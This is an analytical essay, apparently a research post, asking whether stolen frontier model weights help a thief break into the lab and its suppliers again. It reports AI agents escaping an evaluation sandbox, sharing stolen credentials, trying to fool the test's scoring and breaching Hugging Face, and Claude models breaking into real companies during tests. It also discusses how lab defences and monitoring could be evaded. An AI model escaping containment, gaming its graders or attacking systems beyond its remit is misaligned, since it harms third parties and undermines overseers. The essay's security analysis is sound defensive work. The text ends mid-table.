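Anthropic's Model 2 is the best public example, and the company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models like it. Model 2 improved on Mythos 5 by less than Mythos had improved on Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz estimated the improvement at about a month's progress, which would lengthen the lead from 6.5 months to 7.5 and the window from 2.5 to 3.5. That estimate came from a general index, so Model 2's lead in hacking could be larger or smaller.

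Other models could give a thief a longer head start. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Such a delay protects the public from customers who would misuse the model, but it also makes the weights more valuable to a thief. If a lab holds a model back for three months and nobody else matches it in that time, the head start more than doubles.

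| Assumption | Lead | Window after four months' preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka's lag for general ability | 3 months | None |
| Low end of AISI's lag for hacking | 4 months | None |
| Middle of Epoch's lag for hacking | 6.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Epoch's lag plus one month, for a model like Model 2 | 7.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Epoch's lag plus three months, for a model held back that long | 9.5 months | 5.5 months |

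The window is sensitive because the preparation time is about as long as the lead, so a change of two or three months in either one can remove the advantage or double it.

### Is a lead of a few months worth stealing?

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee doubts that stealing weights is worth much. Banerjee imagines a thief selling them to another state, perhaps for more than $100 million, but objects that frontier weights add little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. The exception is an unreleased model, and only if it greatly speeds up the thief's own AI research. Banerjee also considers whether AI could help weaker attackers steal models from labs, but thinks this is very unlikely and that states would be the more serious threat anyway.

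The objection is strong for a buyer who wants a generally useful model. It is weaker for hacking, where free models have lagged by closer to six months than two in measurements and are furthest behind on the hardest steps. Banerjee lists misuse with the safeguards removed as a separate reason to steal weights, so the doubt about price was not meant to cover every use.

In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the 2024 report on securing weights, whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation overtakes them. Nevo replied that it depends on the use. Being overtaken matters in economic or strategic competition, although he thought theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. It matters much less if the model can help someone do something terrible,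 because the model can still do that after the lab has built a better one.

Breaking into the lab again doesn't fit neatly into either of Nevo's categories. The lab keeps improving its defences, so an old copy becomes less useful against it, much as it would in a competition. A small supplier that is slow to fix its software could stay vulnerable to the same copy for a long time, but by then a free model might be able to carry out the same attack, and the theft would no longer explain the attacker's success. Nevo's answer shows that an old copy can still do harm, but the compounding effect depends on how much more harm it can do than the free models available at the time.

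### What a leading spy agency would gain

The best state hackers do not need a model to teach them how to hack, and Nevo describes ways for a state to collect zero-days without finding them itself. China requires researchers and companies with any presence in the country to report the flaws they discover to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. Nevo guesses that China has dozens or hundreds of zero-days as a result. A capable attacker can also break into the systems people use to report flaws to software makers and get a steady supply of new ones.

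A state can also pair its own staff with free open-weight models, which are already good at finding flaws but weak at exploiting them. An elite agency's staff are strong at exploitation, so its best alternative to a stolen model is GLM-5.3 working alongside experienced exploit builders. A Chinese agency may also get to use Chinese companies' models before they are public. Neither Epoch's estimate of the lag nor Raschka's accounts for this, so both probably overstate what a leading state would gain from theft.

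The agency doesn't have enough of these people. According to Epoch, the browser maker Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model did not find entirely new kinds of flaw.

Thousands of copies of such a researcher would still greatly help an agency that employs a hundred. The security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that frontier models did a year's worth of its security testing in under three weeks.

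The SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, suggests how such help might matter. Hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service tampered with a software company's updates and gained a way into 18,000 organisations. According to Nevo, they went further in only about 200 of them, and a person controlled each of those attacks. They may have stopped at 200 to avoid attention, but staff time would have limited them anyway, and a stolen copy of a model would ease that limit.

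State hackers' behaviour in 2026 also suggests that they find AI useful. The Russian-speaking group that Anthropic caught, probably linked to the same intelligence service, had its own skills and tools but still used Claude, even though Anthropic might have been watching. Claude mostly helped it work faster and on a larger scale.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI makes it easier to exploit existing weaknesses at scale but does not yet let attackers into systems with sound basic security. That fit the campaigns they reviewed, but the Astra models' later success against AISI's hardened network suggests that even a leading agency might gain some skill from the newest models. A middling state or a criminal gang would gain a great deal.

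Speed is also becoming more valuable to states that rely on a stock of zero-days, because defenders are using AI to find the same flaws. Epoch counted the serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Some of those flaws may have been in a spy agency's stock, and each one becomes less useful as users install the fix. An agency that must keep replacing its zero-days has more reason to want a model that turns new flaws into working exploits faster than its staff can.

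## From a stolen copy to a second break-in: the lab and its suppliers

One theft could make the next one easier in three ways:

- Hacking skill: the thief can use the stolen model to find flaws and break into systems.
- Leftover access: the thief may still have passwords, maps of the network or hidden ways in from the first intrusion.
- Absorbed knowledge: the model may have learned details of the lab's code or methods during training.

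Hacking skill and absorbed knowledge come with the weights, so they depend on the thief having stolen an AI model. A thief who broke in and took only payroll records would still have the same leftover access, including passwords and a map of the lab's systems.

Leftover access, such as working passwords, counts towards the compounding effect, d, when the thief is compared with an attacker who never got in. But an intruder who got just as far and failed to copy the weights would have the passwords too, so the thief's only advantage over that intruder is the model.

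Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists weight theft among the company's risks, along with "our models or others being misappropriated for external attacks into Anthropic systems". No public case shows a thief using a stolen model this way. The closest evidence comes from three sets of incidents in 2026, none of which involved a weight theft followed by an attack.

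### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI is one of its customers. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unreleased research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, both models ran with reduced safeguards in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The agents (running copies of a model that can operate a computer) rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat.

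OpenAI ran Artifactory, a program made by the software company JFrog, so that agents could install software packages. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents got out through it to the internet. They also used it as a message board for sharing tools, files and stolen credentials. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could fool it.

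On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Agents ran their first commands on a Hugging Face machine on 11 July. In under 13 hours they had administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of machines that software manages together. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging system. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but it never went into use.

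Hugging Face noticed within days, using a system in which a language model sorts security alerts. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or software packages. It did not yet know whose model was responsible. Its investigators first tried commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack code. They switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and finished in hours work that would usually take days.

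OpenAI took longer, although it had earlier warnings. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with other instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, responders discovered that agents had made themselves its administrators. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July. It did not link its own models to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, nine days after the first commands ran. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

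Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes any day of the week. OpenAI blocked the test, removed Artifactory from that research environment, cut outbound connections and locked away the weights of the research model's family. It also expanded its monitoring of what models write while reasoning. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

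This is the strongest public evidence that a frontier model's hacking skill works outside a simulated network. The safeguards were down, as they would be on a stolen copy, and the agents got through a real company's defences without anyone directing them. A thief could direct such agents at a useful target.

The agents also had help that a thief might lack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them inside its research environment, so they didn't have to get past the defences that keep outsiders out of a lab. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they reached a frontier model's weights. No one ran the best open-weight model against the same targets, so we can't tell from the incident how much better a stolen copy would be than the best alternative.

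### When one intrusion leaves a key for the next

Leftover access was also a problem in OpenAI's research environment. On 13 July, agents stole a signing key from Artifactory that they could use to forge administrator credentials. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running a different unreleased model found the key and the code for using it in a shared part of the server that anyone on the server could read. They used both to gain administrator access again. They didn't need to keep a hidden program running because they could make new credentials whenever they wanted.

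The later model got in using material that an earlier model's agents had left behind. A human intruder could have left the same key for another human, so the episode is evidence about leftover access rather than about AI in particular.

In early July, by contrast, the agents used hacking skill to make up for access that OpenAI had taken away. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, it stopped giving new research workloads the shared credential that agents had used, and it blocked the routes they had exploited. The agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuilt server starting up, and on 9 July an agent that OpenAI's network controls had blocked got out through further weaknesses in Artifactory.

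A lab that discovers a theft can replace its keys and rebuild its servers, which makes most of the thief's remaining access useless but leaves the stolen copy as skilled as before. If the lab never discovers the theft, the thief may keep both the access and the skilled copy, although ordinary maintenance will gradually make old passwords and maps of the lab's systems out of date.

### What a model may know about its maker

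Knowledge the model has absorbed would be harder for a lab to deal with, because the lab can't change what a stolen copy has learned the way it can change a password. The public evidence for this channel is indirect.

The best evidence again comes from OpenAI. The research agents that set up a new message board on 8 July had trained during the period when earlier agents were using Artifactory to exchange notes and reach the internet. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the model had increasingly probed and exploited the systems around it. Some of those attempts earned a reward, which made the behaviour more likely. The weights therefore probably encoded a tendency to attack OpenAI's own research systems, and perhaps some knowledge of how to do it.

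A habit is less useful to a thief than a memorised password or network map. The agents were also working in their training environment, so they could examine it directly instead of relying on memory. Artifactory is a commercial product that a strong model might have learned to exploit anyway, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined the board too. A fairer test would put an equally capable model from another lab in the same sandbox and measure whether it took longer to escape.

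There is also evidence that labs don't fully control what their models learn from. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one of Anthropic's mechanisms for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into training data. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on models' private reasoning in a fraction of its runs. No one has reported that these mistakes put network maps or passwords into the weights, but they make it harder to assume that nothing sensitive got in.

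A stolen copy could reveal likely flaws in the lab's code even if it had memorised none of that code. According to The Next Web, Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems. A thief could ask a stolen Claude to write similar programs and study the mistakes it tends to make. Some of the same mistakes might be in Anthropic's code, though reviewers and other tools would have caught many of them. This is speculation, and Anthropic could test it more easily than outsiders could.

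A stolen model's knowledge of its lab's systems probably adds little for a thief who copied the weights by hacking deep into the lab, because that thief has already seen the network. It could matter more to someone who bought the weights or got them from a single insider, but it would go out of date as the lab changed its systems. For example, OpenAI's Artifactory server was no longer in that environment in August, so a copy that had learned its weaknesses in July could not have used them there.

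### Why suppliers matter

A thief can also attack a lab through its suppliers. A lab has many suppliers, often with weaker security than its own, and has to trust them with its weights or access to its systems. A cloud host may hold the weights. A software maker such as JFrog supplies programs that run inside the lab's network. Evaluators and data-labelling firms employ people with accounts on the lab's systems.

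Artifactory shows why attackers may be tempted to go through a software maker. The agents used a flaw in JFrog's product and never had to break into JFrog itself. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that the release notes for JFrog's fixed version list eight flaws credited to OpenAI. Every customer running a vulnerable version was potentially exposed until it installed the fixes.

OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer. On 17 July, before it knew that its own agents were involved, it asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. A thief who controlled such a platform could look for the lab's private files there or try to tamper with something the lab downloads.

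The number of suppliers helps a thief with a stolen copy, but it also helps one using a free model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open-weight model has a 5% chance of breaking into any one supplier and a stolen copy has an 8% chance. Treating the attempts as independent, the chance of getting into at least one supplier is:

| Suppliers attacked | Open-weight model | Stolen copy | Difference |
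|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| 20 | 64% | 81% | 17 points |
| 100 | 99.4% | Almost 100% | Under 1 point |

When an attacker can try twenty suppliers, a small advantage against each one adds up to a large advantage overall. With a hundred, an attacker using the free model almost always breaks into at least one, so the stolen copy adds almost nothing. Real suppliers aren't independent, since many run the same software, and most of them can't provide a route to the weights. The stolen copy would therefore matter most against the few suppliers, such as the large cloud hosts, that are both close to the weights and hard to break into.

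### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced that it would give the model to selected companies. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI models, and worked out where to find Mythos Preview. According to Fortune (2026), another group had leaked those details, which concerned Anthropic's past practices.

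The group used the model regularly, though reportedly not for hacking. Bloomberg's source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group still had access when the story appeared on 21 April.

This is probably the episode Anthropic described in its August risk report, in which data-labelling contractors had access for two weeks. Press reports described an evaluation contractor instead, but the month, the model and the two weeks match. The Next Web also reports that the route into Anthropic's models stayed open for several weeks in total.

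Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, not from its own monitoring, and closed the route the same day. According to the company, nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

The vendors' weak screening made such access more likely. Outside vendors vetted the approximately 50,000 people who had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic has since written that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of those vendors. An intelligence service wouldn't have needed a frontier model to get someone hired there.

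The case is a small example of compounding in which information stolen from Mercor helped a different group get in through another supplier, and no stolen model was involved. It also shows how quickly people can reach a restricted model through a firm the lab trusts. But the contractors could only send requests to Mythos Preview. Copying its weights would have required access to much better protected systems, and the case provides no evidence that a data-labelling account can lead to that access.

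### Claude's break-ins during outside tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Claude models had broken into three real organisations during the tests. These tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, the security firm that also tested GPT-6 Astra. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

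Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. In four runs it attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's online application, stopping when it concluded that the target was real.

Claude Mythos 5 had the widest reach. It published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it in the roughly one hour before the registry's security systems removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company that routinely checks new packages for malware. Claude had not chosen the company as a target, but it obtained credentials from that system and used them to reach more of the company's infrastructure.

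Anthropic started its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking evaluations that day and had found the three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

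In July the company had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, but it later concluded that Claude had been reckless and had explained away clear evidence that the targets were real. This distinction matters little for theft, because a thief would order the model to attack.

When outside testers run pre-release models with reduced hacking safeguards, Anthropic now requires them to use a sealed sandbox by default, check the seal before each evaluation, state which systems are in scope, and monitor the model as it works. Anthropic acknowledges that its big security effort that spring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

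These incidents are better evidence that ordinary companies are vulnerable than that a stolen frontier model gives attackers a special advantage. In the July account, Claude succeeded with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. A good open-weight model might have managed many of the same break-ins. The incidents are also not direct evidence about attacks on a lab, because the tests ran on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems.

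### A second theft, stage by stage

A thief with a stolen copy would still have to complete every stage of a second theft. The ratings below are judgements based on the incidents above and the earlier tests, not measurements.

| Stage | Help from a capable model | What could still stop the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a route | Large | Missing private details about the lab |
| Getting in | Large for software flaws, small for recruiting staff | Well-maintained systems, loyal staff |
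| Moving through the network | Very large | Physical isolation, independent layers of defence |
| Staying unnoticed | Uncertain | Alert defenders, decoys |
| Reaching the weights | Moderate | Few authorised accounts, approval by two people |
| Getting the weights out | Small | File size, blocked or limited connections |

Choosing a route into the lab takes a lot of reading and checking, which a model can do for every known supplier at once. But the contractors who reached Mythos Preview needed leaked details to find it, and a stolen model can't supply facts that were neither public nor in its training data. A thief may have such facts from the first intrusion.

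A capable model also removes much of the skilled labour needed to find and exploit software flaws. It helps far less with bribing an employee. A model can suggest whom to approach and draft the messages, but a person has to win the employee's trust, deliver the money and risk arrest. Intelligence services have done this work for generations, and if they recruit a good insider, they may not need the model's hacking skill at this stage.

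Once the thief is inside, the model's speed matters most. Human teams often lose time working out what each new machine and password gives them. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents tried different paths in parallel and shared what worked. AISI's Zero Energy tests suggest that the newest models can also take over a hardened office network on their own. But software can't reach a computer that has no connection to the network unless a person carries something in or out or the lab makes a mistake. Labs can't use this kind of isolation for the models they sell.

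Alert defenders are a harder obstacle to judge. OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test continue in June, but they knew the activity came from their own evaluation and might have treated a foreign intruder very differently. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, notes that the early probing in the Hugging Face incident appeared as separate weak signals, each too minor to trigger a full response. It recommends decoys such as fake passwords and servers, because AI agents struggle to tell them from real ones and defenders can be confident that anyone using them is an intruder.

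A lab also needs to respond quickly once it notices an attack. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and took control of an underlying server. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

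The systems that hold the weights should be better protected than the rest of the network. Anthropic has cut the number of people and programs with standing access to them, and the two-person rule means one stolen account shouldn't be enough to reach the weights. The stolen model could look for flaws in the software that enforces the rule, or help the thief take over a second account, but it can't make an honest employee approve a request that looks wrong.

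Finally, the thief has to move a very large file. The largest transfer that OpenAI describes in the Hugging Face incident was 731 megabytes. Weights the size of Kimi K3's would be about 3,800 times larger. A model can look for a forgotten connection or disguise the traffic, but it can't make the file much smaller without damaging it or send data faster than the connection allows. Anthropic limits upload speeds and now has its clusters block outbound traffic by default. A thief might avoid some of these controls by taking a copy held by a cloud host or another supplier, if that supplier protects it less carefully.

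## When the owner uses the same model to defend itself

The main reply to the argument is that the lab had the model first. The lab can run it on more chips than most thieves have, let it read source code that outsiders can't see, and fix the security flaws it finds. A stolen copy then looks for flaws in systems that an identical model has already searched. How much this protects the lab depends on how many flaws the first search misses and how quickly people fix the ones it finds.

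### How many flaws survive the owner's search

Call one attempt by a model to find flaws in a piece of software a run. Two runs of the same model differ because the model makes some of its choices at random and so follows different leads. Let r be the probability that one run finds a particular flaw. The probability that the flaw survives n runs by the owner, and that the attacker then finds it in m runs, is:

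(1 − r)^n × [1 − (1 − r)^m]

Here (1 − r)^n is the probability that all the owner's runs miss the flaw, and the part in square brackets is the probability that at least one of the attacker's runs finds it.

The table applies the formula to 100 equally hard flaws and an attacker who makes 100 runs. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real lab.

| Chance that one run finds a given flaw (r) | Owner's runs (n) | Flaws the attacker finds if the owner never searched | Flaws the attacker finds after the owner's search |
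|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | About 63 | About 3 |
| 0.001 | 300 | About 10 | About 7 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | About 10 | About 0.5 |

In the first row, the owner's search removes 95% of the flaws the attacker would have found. In the second row, where the flaws are harder to find, the same 300 runs remove only about a quarter of them, and the owner needs ten times as many runs to remove 95%.

The owner's best protection is to search much more than the attacker does. If both make the same number of runs, the attacker can expect to find up to 25 of the 100 flaws, depending on r. That maximum falls to about 11 if the owner makes three times as many runs, and to about 1 if the owner makes thirty times as many.

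A state would have no reason to stop at 100 runs, because runs are cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost Anthropic under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. At that rate, the attacker's 100 runs would cost under $2,000 and the owner's 3,000 runs under $60,000. A lab can easily afford that for one program, but the lab relies on a great many programs.

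Values of r around 0.01 are realistic for at least some flaws. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Heelan (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 model on a Linux flaw that Heelan had already found by hand. The model found it in 8 of 100 runs when given only the most relevant code, and in 1 of 100 when given much more. In one of the other runs, it found a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about.

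The averages in the table also understate the risk a little, because an attacker may need only one good flaw. In the last row, the attacker finds half a flaw on average but still has a 38% chance of finding at least one. An older paper, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, recounts earlier arguments that a defender must work much harder than a dedicated attacker to prevent even one break-in, and that testing a large system brings diminishing returns once the obvious bugs are gone.

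The formula relies on three assumptions that are not quite true: runs are independent of each other, the owner fixes every flaw it finds before the attacker looks, and both sides are equally good at directing the model.

### Do two searchers find the same flaws?

The owner's search helps only if it finds the flaws the thief would have found. Studies of human researchers suggest that two searchers often find different flaws.

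Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile in a typical year, and 40% over the full 14 years. Ablon and Bogart suggested the overlap was low because people who build exploits privately look for different flaws, and use different methods, from people who report them publicly.

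The 5.7% figure probably understates how often two parties find the same flaw. A critic on the blog hboeck pointed out that nobody can calculate the true rate without seeing every other private stockpile. If a second spy agency found one of the group's flaws and kept it secret, the study would have counted it as a flaw nobody else had found.

A larger study, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), found more overlap. Of the more than 2,600 flaws it examined, 12.7% had been reported by at least two separate parties. The rate was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser and 21.9% for its Android phone software. For both products, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report. Heartbleed, a well-known flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for three years before researchers at Google and at a Finnish company found it within days of each other.

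A lab and a thief would probably overlap more than these researchers did, because they would have the same model, while the researchers had different skills, tools and interests. Research on AI models does find much more overlap. If the lab and the thief overlapped as little as the researchers did, the lab's search would hardly matter.

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and agent program twice each on a working product whose flaws were not yet public. Depending on the combination, 35% to 83% of everything found across the two runs appeared in both. The first run had therefore already found about half to nine-tenths of what the second run found.

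Running the same model again still finds new flaws, but fewer each time. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical scans of Pillow, a widely used image library, by a small OpenAI model. On average, three scans produced 76% of the findings from all ten combined, and five produced 86%. The easy flaws turn up almost every time. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), 85% of the flaws that models found and a conventional scanner also reported appeared in all five identical scans. Of the models' other reports, some of which may have been false alarms, only 14% appeared in all five.

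Repeated runs of the same model aren't independent either. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten small models four attempts each at finding 95 real flaws. They work for AISLE, a company that sells AI flaw-finding and had discovered all 95 with its own system. A single attempt found on average 68% of the flaws found in all four, and a model's attempts agreed with each other more than independent attempts would have.

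The owner's extra runs therefore find fewer flaws than the formula predicts. But the thief's copy has the same weaknesses, so many of the flaws the owner's runs keep missing will be hard for the thief to find too. The thief could get around this by adding a different model. In the AISLE test, one attempt by each of the four best models found about 68 flaws, compared with 65 for four attempts by the best model. Galea Curmi and Wilde found that 14% of the 265 flaws in their study were caught by only one model. A lab should also search with other companies' models, since a thief can download the open-weight ones for free.

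The assumption of equal skill may matter less for a frontier model than for a weaker one. When Galea Curmi and Wilde replaced a bare request to look for flaws with detailed instructions, the open-weight GLM-5.1 found about 72 confirmed flaws per run, up from about 31. OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.5 rose only from 80 to about 87. A thief who writes better instructions than the lab would probably gain some advantage, but not a large one.

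### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The largest public test of the owner's advantage is Project Glasswing. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in their own software (Anthropic, 2026). The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, whose products AI labs rely on heavily.

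Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The internet services company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150.

The figure of 10,000 is Anthropic's own count, and outsiders could not check most of it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the company's refusal to release details a big problem, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding them. Anthropic had a good reason to hold back details of unfixed flaws, since publishing them would help attackers.

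Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which the company uses. The model flagged 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real, at any severity | 1,587 |
| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
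| Reported to the software's maintainers | About 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Most of the model's reports were real, but only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic reported had a known patch six weeks after the launch. The reported flaws include 175 that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers had asked for them directly. Anthropic expected many more patches to follow and thought its count missed some that maintainers had released without an announcement. But it also acknowledged a bottleneck, because serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch and some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly.

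If the owner is slow to fix the flaws it finds, it can lose most of the benefit of searching for them. The next table repeats the three cases but assumes the owner fixes only some of those flaws before the attacker arrives.

| Case | All found flaws fixed | 90% fixed | 14% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.01, 300 owner runs | 3 | 9 | 55 |
| r = 0.001, 300 owner runs | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| r = 0.001, 3,000 owner runs | 0.5 | 1.4 | 8 |

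At 14%, the attacker finds nearly as many flaws as if the owner had never searched. A lab should do much better on its own code, because it doesn't have to wait for volunteers. Anthropic reported that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks. The 14% figure applies better to open-source programs from outside the lab, although the lab can sometimes write its own fix or stop using the program.

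Owners can also find a flaw and then dismiss it. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model check its own reports, as a busy security team might. Across all runs, the models kept 3,979 real findings and wrongly threw out 455, or about one in ten, not counting those they had kept in another form.

Even organizations with many skilled defenders have security flaws that a model can find. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) relays a June Associated Press report that US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos against their own classified systems and that it found flaws within hours. The account comes from one unnamed official, who did not say that the model had exploited anything. It doesn't give the number or severity of the flaws, or say whether they have been fixed. But if these agencies had flaws that Mythos could find, a lab rated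 at or just below SL3 almost certainly does too.

### Where the owner's search does not reach

The lab can search its own systems with its best model, but many of its suppliers have to search theirs without it. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations to the project's original 50 or so. The company thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. For a supplier that has never used such a model, the relevant figure in the first table is 63 rather than 3.

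Government restrictions can make this worse. After the US export order in June, iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported calls to remove the controls because they put defenders at a disadvantage.

Labs can help their suppliers search for security flaws. Anthropic has promised to scan any open-source package it adopts in future, and it lets approved security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. Suppliers can also use open-weight models, which catch up with a stolen copy over time. Small firms may still lack the staff to deal with the flaws a model finds.

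Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders should run offensive AI on their own systems before attackers do. They had in mind criminals who attack thousands of victims for money and need only a few attacks to work, but a thief trying every supplier of one lab could also fail at most of them and still succeed. Only the suppliers that had searched their systems for weaknesses and repaired them would be hard to get into.

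Some flaws stay unpatched for months after someone finds them. RAND found that minor software updates came every 20 days on average for mobile phones but only every 178 days for industrial control systems. That 178-day interval is nearly as long as the 6.5-month lead a newly stolen model might have over open-weight models. If a lab can't patch a device, it can sometimes disconnect it or add another layer of protection, but only if it knows about the flaw.

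The formula also treats the software as fixed, but labs change theirs every day, and each change can introduce flaws that earlier runs could not have found. A lab would have to keep searching for as long as it keeps writing code. Constant change also hurts the thief, because it can break exploits. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because the software had changed, not because someone else had found the flaw.

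Searching code also doesn't stop an employee from taking a bribe or giving a password to a convincing caller. The model can still help catch such attacks as they happen. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped staff stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. But this kind of defense depends on noticing every attempt, while a software flaw has to be patched only once.

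### When the lab has a newer model

The reply is strongest once the lab has trained its next generation of models, because the lab is then defending itself with a better model than the one the thief is using to attack it.

Mozilla's results with Firefox suggest how large the difference can be. It found 271 flaws in version 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. A more thorough search may explain some of the increase, but the newer model clearly found many flaws that the older one had missed.

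Suppose the lab's new model has a 0.01 chance of finding each flaw per run and the thief's old copy has a 0.001 chance. After 300 runs by the lab, the thief's 100 runs find on average about 0.5 of the 100 flaws, compared with 7 if the lab had used the old model instead. The new model helps the lab as much as ten times as many runs of the old one would have.

The same calculation gives a worrying result for a supplier whose model is older than the thief's. If the supplier has 100 flaws and makes 300 runs, each with a 0.001 chance of finding any given flaw, and the thief makes 100 runs, each with a 0.01 chance, the thief would find on average about 47 flaws that the supplier missed. A lab that steadily improves its own defences may therefore lead a thief to attack its suppliers instead.

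Timing usually favours the lab, because it has each new model before a thief can steal it. The exception is the first few weeks after a model is trained, when the lab has not had time to use it to find and fix weaknesses in its systems. A thief who was already in the network could wait and steal the new weights then. The lab may also be unable to use a new model that it doesn't trust. When OpenAI locked away its research models after the Hugging Face break-in, it also gave up their help in defending itself.

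A thorough search makes theft less likely, but it doesn't always reduce the compounding effect, d. Take the 100 harder flaws again, assume that any one of them is enough for a break-in, and let the thief's best alternative be half as likely as the stolen copy to find each flaw per run. With 100 runs by the attacker, the chances of a break-in are:

| Owner's search | With the stolen copy | With the best alternative | Difference |
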